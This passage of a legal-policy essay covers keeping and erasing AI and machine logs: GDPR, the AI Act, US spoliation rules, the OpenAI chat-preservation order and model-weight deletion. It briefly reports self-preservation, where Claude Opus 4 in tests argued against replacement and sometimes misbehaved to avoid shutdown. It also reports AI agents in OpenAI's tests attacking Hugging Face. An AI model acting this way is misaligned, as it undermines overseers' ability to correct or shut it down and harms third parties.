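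Two exceptions to Article 17 matter most for logs. A controller may refuse to erase data it needs to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If the car hit the cyclist, the carmaker could keep the video for the expected lawsuit even if he asked it to delete everything. But it could keep only what it needed for the claim, which wouldn't include last month's footage of him riding to work. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit probably isn't enough, since a company could cite that for any record.

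An injured cyclist is more likely to want the video preserved. If he needs the data for a legal claim, he can ask the carmaker under Article 18 to restrict it instead of deleting it. The carmaker must then store the data and may use it for little besides legal claims. But he has to ask before the carmaker's routine deletion, and he may not know that the video exists.

The GDPR exempts a private person's purely personal or household activities. In the household example, that probably covers the woman's log of her own email, so the person described in the misdirected file couldn't use the GDPR to make her delete it. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A robot that stays indoors is probably exempt, but one that films passers-by may not be. The company that supplies the AI model isn't exempt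 and has to answer requests about its own copy.

### The limit on blanket retention

Companies can refuse to erase data that the law requires them to keep, so a government could weaken the right to erasure by requiring them to keep everything. The Court of Justice limited this power in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a case about a 2006 EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

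The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but it struck down the directive because the interference with privacy went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. It didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and it set no objective criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years.

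Governments then tried to save their national laws, with limited success:

- In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled that EU countries couldn't require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, but could require targeted retention against serious crime.
- In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It also allowed "quick freeze" orders, which make a company hold on to data it already has.
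- In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only 4 weeks and other communications data for 10, so a short retention period doesn't rescue a blanket duty.
- In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), it let France use retained internet addresses against online piracy, provided that companies stored them separately from data that could reveal people's private lives.

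These cases concern communications data, and they don't forbid a crash recorder that stores 20 seconds of speed and braking. However, a law that made every household agent keep its full log for the police would closely resemble the 2006 directive, and an agent's log reveals more because it contains the messages themselves. A quick freeze is easier to defend because, like an event lock, it changes nothing for most people, and the duty to keep begins only when the authorities have a reason to want particular data.

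### The AI Act's six months

The EU AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and safety parts of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts. Three articles divide the work:

- **Article 12** concerns design. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the European Commission's *Article 12* shows that the level of traceability has to suit the system's purpose.
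- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep those logs for at least six months. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.
- **Article 26(6)** puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act, also gives the minimum as six months.

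These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the EU has postponed them. Zhao reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I.

Suppose a company uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants in 2028, and a rejected applicant asks it to erase his data after two months. The company can refuse to erase the required log because it is legally obliged to keep it. After seven months, that obligation has ended if six months was the right period, and the company needs another reason to keep the log, such as a discrimination claim. The AI Act therefore sets a six-month minimum, and the GDPR determines how much longer the company may keep the log.

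The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. For self-driving cars, Britain's Law Commissions recommended keeping data for 39 months. The Act's articles on logs also don't require tamper evidence, so a provider could comply with a log that it can rewrite unnoticed.

The Act will have little direct effect on the records in cars and aircraft, because Annex I lists the EU's vehicle and aviation safety laws in a part to which Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't apply. The Commission has to take Article 12 into account when it writes new technical rules in those fields, but not the six-month retention duties in Articles 19 and 26.

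A private person using an agent at home has no duty to keep logs under the Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity. An agent that handles someone's email probably isn't high-risk either. The provider has no duty to keep a log that exists only on the user's computer, because the provider doesn't control it. An employer that used the same agent to rank job applicants would be a deployer and would have to keep the logs.

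### A stricter rule for stockbrokers

US securities law imposes a demanding duty to keep records. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep business communications for three years and some other records, such as ledgers, for six. It also regulates how they store electronic records, and until 2023 it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Firms complained that they had to run an archive solely for the regulator, separate from the systems they used every day.

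The SEC therefore let firms keep an audit trail instead. The trail must log every change and deletion, with the time and the identity of the person responsible, if any, so that the firm can recreate the original record.

The rule works only if firms get their messages into the archive, since write-once storage can't preserve messages that never reach it. In September 2022 the SEC announced that 16 Wall Street firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties, mostly because staff had discussed business in text messages on their own phones and the firms hadn't kept the messages.

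### The duty to preserve evidence

In the United States, a person who can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve the evidence relevant to it. This duty comes from court decisions and applies to private people as well as companies. It may be the only record-keeping duty the woman in the household example ever has.

The duty can begin before anybody sues. A legal brief by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the news organisations suing OpenAI, cites a 2001 appeals court ruling that the duty begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation. For a driver who has just injured someone, the duty probably begins at once. For the woman, it may begin when she learns that her agent sent a confidential file to a stranger. She would then have to turn off any automatic deletion that might remove the relevant part of her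 log. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. She wouldn't have to keep the rest of her email forever, and the duty generally doesn't oblige anyone to start recording.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court may do if a party loses electronic records. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court must first find three things:

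1. The party should have preserved the information because it expected litigation.
2. It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through further discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

If all three are true and the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The court may impose severe measures only if it also finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost record was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

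Suppose someone sues the woman over the misdirected file, and the entry in which she approved the address is missing from her log. That entry may have been the only record of her approval. If her software deleted it after 30 days because she forgot to change a setting, the court could order only measures to cure the harm. If she deleted it herself an hour after getting a letter from the other side's lawyer, the court could infer intent and might tell the jury to assume she had approved the wrong address.

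Intent matters because of what a deletion suggests about the missing record. A person who destroys a record to keep it out of court probably thought it would hurt her case. A careless person is as likely to lose evidence that would have helped her, so a court can infer little from carelessness about what the record contained. US appeals courts used to disagree about whether a jury could conclude from negligence alone that a lost record was unfavourable. Judicature's *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists several that had allowed this, including the one that covers New York. An earlier version of the rule protected parties from penalties under the court rules for data lost in the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. The committee that replaced it wrote, in a note reprinted by e-Discovery Team, that the earlier version hadn't coped with the growth of electronic data and that courts were applying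 very different standards.

The change disadvantages injured people. A company that carelessly loses the best evidence escapes the most severe penalties, and its opponent may be unable to prove that the loss was deliberate. Timing is often the best clue to intent, so a log that records when someone deleted an entry can help settle the question. A 2025 appeals court decision also made intent somewhat easier to prove by holding that a court need only find it more likely than not.

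Rule 37(e) doesn't govern state courts, which hear many crash cases and have their own rules. The 2015 rule also left the law on physical evidence unchanged, so an owner who crushes a car instead of wiping its recorder may face a different standard. Knowingly destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### The order to keep deleted chats

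The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and the best evidence for that claim was in the users' chats.

ChatGPT normally kept users' chats, but users could delete a single chat, delete their whole account, or use a "Temporary Chat" that disappeared when they closed it. In its objection to the preservation order, OpenAI (2025) explained that it purged deleted chats, deleted accounts and Temporary Chats from its systems within 30 days. It also removed logs from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, after 30 days.

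In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of this data. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers asked again in May, citing figures that suggested OpenAI was deleting a significant volume of chats. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

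The order reached well beyond people who read news through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most API customers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. If the woman's agent had used the ordinary API that summer, OpenAI would have kept the agent's requests and replies beyond the usual 30 days.

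OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence that the deleted chats would help them. It said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The irrelevant chats could include people's health worries, household budgets and business secrets. OpenAI also said that compliance would take extensive engineering work, and that it had told The Times about its deletion practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months. The publishers point to a January 2024 letter in which The Times had asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, so OpenAI had reason to know that The Times cared about the chats.

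Wang's main concern was that the missing chats might differ from the remaining ones. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation. Suppose 60 chats in a million reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of all others. About 33 in a million of the remaining chats would then reproduce an article, so a sample of them would understate the rate of copying by nearly half.

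That argument is sound if the people who copied articles deleted more, but nobody had shown that they did. It also applies poorly to the API, because API customers couldn't choose individual logs to delete. Testing it would require only a random sample of deleted chats. On May 16, Wang declined to reconsider the order and asked for a way to compare chats that users had marked for deletion with the rest. She later endorsed a sampling plan from OpenAI but left the order in force. The public copy of the publishers' 2026 brief redacts the results of the comparison.

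District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Users had little chance to argue for their own privacy. Wang had denied one request to join the case on procedural grounds, which left OpenAI to make the argument for them. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to do so, but as the defendant it might also have been hurt by the evidence.

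For European users, the order conflicted with the right to erasure. Article 17's exception for legal obligations applies only to obligations under EU or member-state law, so it doesn't cover an order from a New York court. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have struggled to show that a German user's deleted chat about her health was necessary for a dispute over news articles. OpenAI's page for users included a question about whether the order violated the GDPR. The company answered that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

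The preservation order lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which both sides agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains named by the publishers, wherever the users were. The agreement left the ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) in place.

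In October OpenAI said the stored data dated from April to September 2025. It presumably reaches back to April because chats users deleted that month were still within the 30-day retention period when Wang issued the order. An American who deleted a chat that June could therefore no longer assume it was gone, while a French user's chat was no longer subject to the order.

### The chats that users hadn't deleted

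OpenAI wrote in October that it wouldn't hand over the stored deleted chats "at this time". The publishers instead got a sample of the chats OpenAI normally kept. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then refused to hand over the full sample and proposed to search it for conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

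Judge Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without news content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a copyright exception. Wang had relied on the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the chats. These measures protect users, but a long personal conversation can reveal who wrote it even without a name.

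In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for each conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She postponed a decision on penalties.

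In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked for penalties again. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after The Times sued and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted the originals. They also allege, as evidence of intent, that OpenAI told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already built tools to do so. They want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially and systematically reproduced their work, and to tell the jury so.

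These are one side's claims. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to avoid having to prove their case, and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. The claim about deletions after the order may be the most dangerous for OpenAI, because a different part of Rule 37 lets a court punish disobedience of its orders without finding any intent to deprive. Wang had said at a hearing in February that OpenAI's compliance was still an open issue.

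### Four deletions

The table shows how these rules apply to a private person who deletes her own copy of a record and to a company that deletes its copy. The entries on preservation describe US law.

| Deletion | Private owner | Company |
|---|---|---|
| After an uneventful month | She may generally delete what she likes. | Under the GDPR it must delete personal data it no longer needs. It must keep the logs of a high-risk AI system for at least six months, once that duty applies. A US broker-dealer must keep business messages for three years. |
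| The day after a crash | She must keep relevant records if she can expect a claim. Connecticut and New Jersey also ban deleting a car's crash data for a time after certain crashes. | It must stop routine deletion of relevant data if it can expect a claim. An airline may have to keep its cockpit recording for 60 days. The GDPR lets a company keep what it needs for legal claims. |
| After someone files a lawsuit | She must keep relevant records. If she deletes one to keep it from the other side, a federal court may presume that it was unfavourable to her. | The same rules apply. A court can also order it to keep records that its users have deleted. |
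| At a bystander's request | The GDPR doesn't oblige her to agree if her use is purely personal. If she expects a lawsuit, she mustn't delete relevant records even if he asks. | Under the GDPR it must delete his data if he has a valid ground, unless an exception applies, such as a legal duty to keep the data or a need for it in a legal claim. If he needs the data for his own claim, he can ask the company to keep it. |

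## Destroying the system itself

When a leasing company sends a wrecked car to the crusher, nobody there may think about the crash record. Most people assume that they may break up or throw away what they own, and for ordinary things the law largely allows this. The assumption is weaker when the machine contains evidence that somebody else needs. The case for letting people switch a machine off is much stronger, but it doesn't support a right to destroy the machine.

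### Switching off, wiping, wrecking and deleting

Switching a machine off stops it from acting but doesn't erase its permanent storage. The shutdown can erase data held only in temporary memory, such as a step that an agent's harness hadn't yet saved. After an accident, switching off a device can also protect evidence. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand limits what people may do to a crashed aircraft, but its rules let a person disconnect or deactivate the voice and flight data recorders, which keeps them from overwriting their recordings.

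Wiping a machine's memory removes the record but may leave the machine working normally. An AI agent's memory often consists of notes that the harness saves and shows to the model in later sessions. An owner might wipe the notes, the action log or both.

Destroying the hardware destroys physical evidence as well as records, and no server has a copy of a worn brake or a cracked joint.

Destroying an AI model means deleting its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. One model may serve millions of people, so deleting every copy affects far more than one machine.

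| Act | What it stops | What evidence it may destroy | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | The machine | Whatever was only in temporary memory | Usually |
| Wiping the memory | Possibly nothing | Logs and notes stored on the machine | Only from a copy |
| Destroying the hardware | That machine | Records stored only there, and physical evidence | No |
| Deleting the weights | Everything that runs on the model | The means of testing the model, but not the logs | Not without a copy, since retraining would give a somewhat different model |

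Weights are useful to an investigator mainly in combination with a log, because the log shows which messages to give the model. In the household example, someone with both could give the model the same messages it received that morning and see whether it proposes the wrong address again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one rerun would prove little. But if the model never proposed the wrong address in 100 reruns, its error rate would probably be below 3 percent, and the harness or the woman herself would look more likely to be at fault. Without the weights, the log would still show what happened, but nobody could find out how likely it was to happen again.

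A power to stop a machine doesn't imply a power to destroy it. *The Right To Destroy* (Strahilevitz, 2005), an article on property law, describes early American courts that regarded destruction as the most extreme use of property. They inferred that an owner who could destroy a thing could also do something milder with it, but the reverse doesn't follow. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague should hit the emergency stop without asking who owns the robot, because the danger is immediate and the owner can switch the robot on again later. Those reasons wouldn't justify smashing the robot's computer afterwards, since the danger would have passed and the owner couldn't just switch the robot back on.

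Governments can also stop a model without destroying it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. A company can obey that kind of order by cutting off customers' access while keeping the weights.

### The argument from property

Roman law gave owners the right to use up or destroy what was theirs. Strahilevitz defends a qualified version of that right, and his argument has roughly five steps:

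1. Owners may use their property, keep other people away from it and control who gets it next. Destruction is an extreme form of all these powers. Someone who smashes her own vase has excluded everyone else from it permanently.
2. Rational people seldom destroy valuable things, because it costs them money. An owner who does so probably gets something she values more, such as privacy or a way to express an opinion.
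3. People create more if they know they can destroy the result. A president who can burn his diary later is more likely to write a frank one.
4. Monitoring owners to prevent destruction would often cost more than the things it saved.
5. An owner should therefore be free to destroy a thing if this does little harm to anyone else.

Strahilevitz concludes that a sane, living owner should be allowed to destroy an ordinary car or vacuum cleaner. But he limits the argument to things with a single owner, and he accepts restrictions where destruction would seriously harm other people.

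His opponents think owners have wider duties. The legal scholar Joseph Sax argues that the owner of a great painting is more like its steward and should have to preserve it for the public. The property scholar Edward McCaffery calls the right to destroy "an embarrassment in Anglo-American law" because it lets people waste things. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) lists many existing limits on the right, including arson laws, zoning and historic preservation rules, and describes it as disfavoured compared with an owner's other rights.

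The best-known case is *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975). Louise Johnston's will told her executor to demolish her house in St. Louis and sell the land. Her neighbours sued, and a Missouri court blocked the demolition. It reasoned that losing the house would harm the neighbours and cost her estate more than $39,000 without benefiting Johnston. Strahilevitz argues that courts in such cases tend to consider the waste but overlook the owner's reasons.

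The two sides disagree much less about destroying evidence than about destroying houses and paintings. Crushing a wrecked car wastes almost nothing, because the wreck is worth little as a car. But it harms the particular person who needs the wreck to prove a claim, and both sides accept that harm to other people can limit an owner's rights.

The second step is also weaker when the property contains evidence. Strahilevitz quotes the law professor Jonathan Turley, who argued that the more incriminating one of Richard Nixon's presidential records was, the more Nixon would gain from destroying it and the more the public would lose. The same is true of an owner whose $20,000 robot has injured a visitor. If she expects a $500,000 claim, she might willingly crush the robot. Her willingness to give up a valuable machine would not show that destroying it did more good than harm.

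### A wreck, an unwanted robot and a computer full of secrets

The property argument is weak in the case of the crashed leased car. If the driver signed the lease, the crash data is hers under the Driver Privacy Act, so the leasing company would destroy her property as well as its own by crushing the car. It would also destroy evidence the cyclist may need. Strahilevitz's concern about the cost of monitoring owners hardly applies here, since the wreck is in a known yard and somebody only has to tell the yard to keep it. Once everyone with a claim has inspected the car and copied its data, the company can scrap it.

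Suppose instead that a man owns a home robot that works and has never hurt anyone, but that he no longer needs. Under Strahilevitz's argument, he may destroy it. McCaffery could object that someone else would have wanted it. His best reason for destroying it is that it has mapped his flat and filmed his guests, but he could protect their privacy by wiping it and giving it away. If he doesn't trust the reset function, he could destroy only the storage chip. The answer would be different if the robot had knocked over a guest last week, even though his ownership would be the same.

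The household agent is a harder case because other people's interests can favour destruction. The woman owns her computer and the files on it but not the model, so smashing the computer wouldn't affect the weights. It would, however, destroy the only local copy of other people's secrets. Strahilevitz points out that presidents burned their papers partly to protect their associates, and the people who write to this woman might want her to destroy her files for the same reason.

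After the agent sends the confidential file to the wrong address, the man it describes wants fewer copies to exist, but he also wants to know how the file got out. Smashing the computer would destroy one copy but not the stranger's, and it might also destroy the evidence that the woman approved the wrong address. She could serve both of his interests better by keeping that morning's log somewhere safe and deleting the unrelated secrets.

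### Wrecks that someone must keep

eCFR's *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* requires the operator of an aircraft in a reportable accident or incident to preserve the wreckage, cargo, mail and records as far as possible until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move the wreckage only to free someone, protect the public or prevent further damage. They should sketch or photograph its original position first if they can.

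This duty falls on the operator, so an airline has to preserve even an aircraft it leases from someone else. The duty also covers the recording media in the cockpit voice recorder and, unlike the 60-day rule, applies whether or not the event ended the flight. In the earlier example of a close call ten minutes after takeoff, erasing the recording would probably breach this duty if the event was reportable.

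The United States has no comparable national rule for crashed cars. Courts usually deal with a missing wreck only after someone has sued. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a man crashed his landlady's car and blamed General Motors because the air bag hadn't inflated. His experts examined the car, but nobody told the company about the claim for nearly three years, and by then someone had repaired the car. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case. It ruled that a person who doesn't control the evidence must still notify the other side if he expects it to disappear. The court didn't require proof that anyone had lost the evidence on purpose, so the result was harsher than Rule 37(e) would allow for carelessly lost electronic records.

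An Illinois court reached a similar result in *American Family Insurance v. Village Pontiac-GMC* (1992). An insurer blamed a fire on a defective car. Its experts examined the remains, but the car was gone before the seller and manufacturer could inspect it. The court barred the insurer's evidence about the car's condition, which ended the case.

In both cases the loss of the car hurt the plaintiff. That gives injured people and their insurers a reason to preserve the car, but it doesn't deter a salvage yard outside the lawsuit. In *Temple Community Hospital* (1999), California's highest court refused to let people sue an outsider for destroying evidence, even deliberately. An injured cyclist's best protection may be to write to the yard immediately, asking it to keep the car, or to buy the wreck.

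Keeping the wreck creates a privacy problem, because cars also store personal data. In 2019 CNBC reported on a crashed Tesla Model 3 that two security researchers had bought. One of them was greentheonly, the hacker who later recovered the missing snapshot in *Benavides*. The car still held contacts from 11 people's phones, calendar entries, the last 73 destinations and a video of the crash, none of it encrypted. Wiping the car before giving it up would have protected those people, but might also have erased the video. It would be better to make a forensic copy for anyone with a claim, then wipe the car before selling it.

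### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy AI models as a remedy for misusing personal data. An early example was its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for most users, who couldn't turn it off. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

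The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, such as pictures of their faces. Read literally, the order would require deleting a model even if only one of the million photos in its training set came from a user. The company also had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had deleted everything.

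The settlement was meant to stop Everalbum from profiting from what it had done. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He complained that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from misused data. If a company has to delete only the photos, it can keep selling the algorithms it trained on them.

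But deleting a model makes it much harder to study what it did. Once a face recognition model is gone, nobody can test whether it misidentified some groups more often than others, or whether an outsider could have extracted users' faces from it. The Everalbum order has an exception for material the company must keep by law, including evidence in pending litigation. The company must tell the FTC what it is keeping and why, and delete it within 30 days after its legal duty to keep the material ends. This exception protects people who have already sued, but not those who haven't yet found out that the model misidentified them.

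In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai then said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models it had trained on them. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long anyone had used them. Nobody had accused Clarifai of breaking the law, and most of the people in the photos would probably have wanted them deleted. But outsiders can no longer test the models to find out how the photos affected them.

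The FTC could require independent tests of a model before it is deleted, or have a third party keep a sealed copy for a fixed period. Keeping a copy would preserve a model built from misused data, and somebody might steal it. Testing before deletion avoids most of that risk, but it is only useful if the testers already know what to look for.

Such orders may become rare. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that deletion was a common remedy under the previous FTC chair, in cases involving companies such as Amazon and Weight Watchers. The OkCupid settlement didn't require deletion. On the day the FTC announced that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule it out. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the government's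 AI Action Plan of July 2025 also tells the FTC to review its final orders, and to review past investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

### A promise to keep the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. The company promised not to delete the weights of any model it had released to the public, or of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

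Anthropic still retires models. According to its *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, while requests to a "retired" model fail. The company explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly with their number. Storing weights is far cheaper. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would fit on one 2-terabyte drive, whereas running it for customers takes racks of expensive chips.

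Anthropic lists four drawbacks of retiring models, which the promise is meant to reduce:

- **Safety:** In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced. It preferred ethical methods, but when the test left it no others, it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement is less final.
- **Users:** Some people prefer an older model even when a newer one is more capable.
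- **Research:** Scientists still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- **Welfare:** Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative of its reasons.

The case for research would hold even if models had no experiences, and it applies to accidents too. If an agent causes harm and Anthropic retires its model before the case reaches court, the company will still have the weights. But an outside investigator would need Anthropic's help to run them, and the promise doesn't cover logs of what the model did.

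Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also leaves out models it used only lightly in-house, and in-house models from before the promise. If Anthropic closed, the promise would not bind a buyer or creditor. Anthropic doesn't explain what it would do if a regulator ordered it to delete a model, but it would presumably have to obey. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz still called the promise a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

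Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript with the weights, but it didn't promise to act on the model's requests. It went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and others may request access through the API. When Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, the company gave it a blog. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models. The Decoder reports that the company repeated its pledge about weights in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

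Some critics object to retiring models at all, even if their weights are preserved. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that retiring them anyway is disrespectful. She also thinks it damages the relationship between models and their makers, which could make later models less safe.

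A model's statements about its own retirement are weak evidence of what, if anything, it experiences. Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias the answers in its interviews. Starlight reports that newer models object much less, but suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship. Her theory is hard to test because she treats both strong and weak objections as signs of harm. Researchers could look for other evidence of such harm by comparing the old models with the new ones, but only if somebody has kept the weights.

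## Should owners have the power to erase? The arguments tested

Owning a machine is a weak reason for destroying evidence inside it. Owners have better reasons for wanting to erase a log, most of which concern privacy and would apply equally to someone renting the machine. The arguments against erasure concern the people a machine may harm. Both sides make claims about how people behave when they are being recorded, and researchers have tested some of these claims on police officers, truckers and drivers of company vehicles.

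### The argument for a power to erase

1. *The log describes the owner's private life.* It usually describes other people's lives too. A home robot films guests, and an agent that reads email copies what friends have written. A defender of the power can reply that these people never agreed to the recording and would mostly be glad to see it gone. That is true of guests at an ordinary dinner, but a guest whom the robot knocked over may want the recording kept.
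2. *People should control the records of their private lives.* An opponent can point out that banks and phone companies keep records that their customers can't erase. The reply is that a household log is more like a diary. Someone who answers her own email creates no log of how she did it, and getting help from a machine shouldn't create a witness against her. But if she sends a letter to the wrong address herself, others can ask her how it happened. When an agent sends it, she may honestly not know, and the log is the nearest thing to a memory of the event.
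3. *Nobody can steal, seize or misuse a log that no longer exists.* This holds only if every copy has gone, and the owner may control just one of them. Removing that one still leaves fewer places to steal it from. Misuse is a real risk, because a record made for one purpose attracts others. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that this happened in US trucking, where the government required devices that log working hours and employers built much wider surveillance of drivers on top of them.
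4. *People who know that a machine is always recording them act and speak less freely.* An opponent can answer that some of what they give up is bad behaviour, such as speeding. At home, though, most of what people would hold back is harmless.

These arguments are meant to show that an owner should be able to erase a log without anyone else's consent, but their premises don't fully support that conclusion. Deleting logs automatically every night would satisfy nearly all of the premises without letting anyone choose which nights to delete. The premises therefore support short retention better than they support letting an owner read a log and then decide whether to keep it. Defending that further power requires cases in which the owner can't wait for automatic deletion.

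### The argument against it

1. *When an autonomous system harms someone, its log may be the only witness.* Often there are others, such as a bystander or the mail service that delivered a message. But they can usually say only what the system did. After AI agents in OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help them read it all. Hugging Face's own records could have shown an attack, but hardly what the agents were trying to achieve.
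2. *After harm, the person who can erase the log has a motive to do so.* The log may also clear her, which gives an innocent owner a reason to keep it. But she can usually read it before deciding, so injured people would tend to get the log only when it hurt their case.
3. *Penalties deter little when nobody notices the loss.* The obvious answer is a larger penalty. New Jersey's penalty for deleting crash data is $5,000. If the authorities noticed one deletion in 50, the expected penalty would be $100, which would hardly worry an owner who hoped to avoid a $50,000 claim. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million to outweigh that claim, and few owners could pay it.

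Under this argument, owners shouldn't be able to erase a log on their own after harm has occurred. It doesn't apply to logs of ordinary days, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict when harm may have happened but nobody knows yet, or when keeping the log is itself dangerous.

### Self-censorship

One of the best-known measurements of self-censorship comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the news. He reported that views dropped by roughly a fifth and that their longer trend also turned downwards.

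Nobody assigned readers at random to surveillance, so something else, such as fading interest in terrorism, could explain part of the drop. The result is still good evidence that people avoid lawful reading when they think someone is keeping a record of it. People ask household agents questions at least as private as a Wikipedia search, so the thought of being recorded probably discourages some of those questions too.

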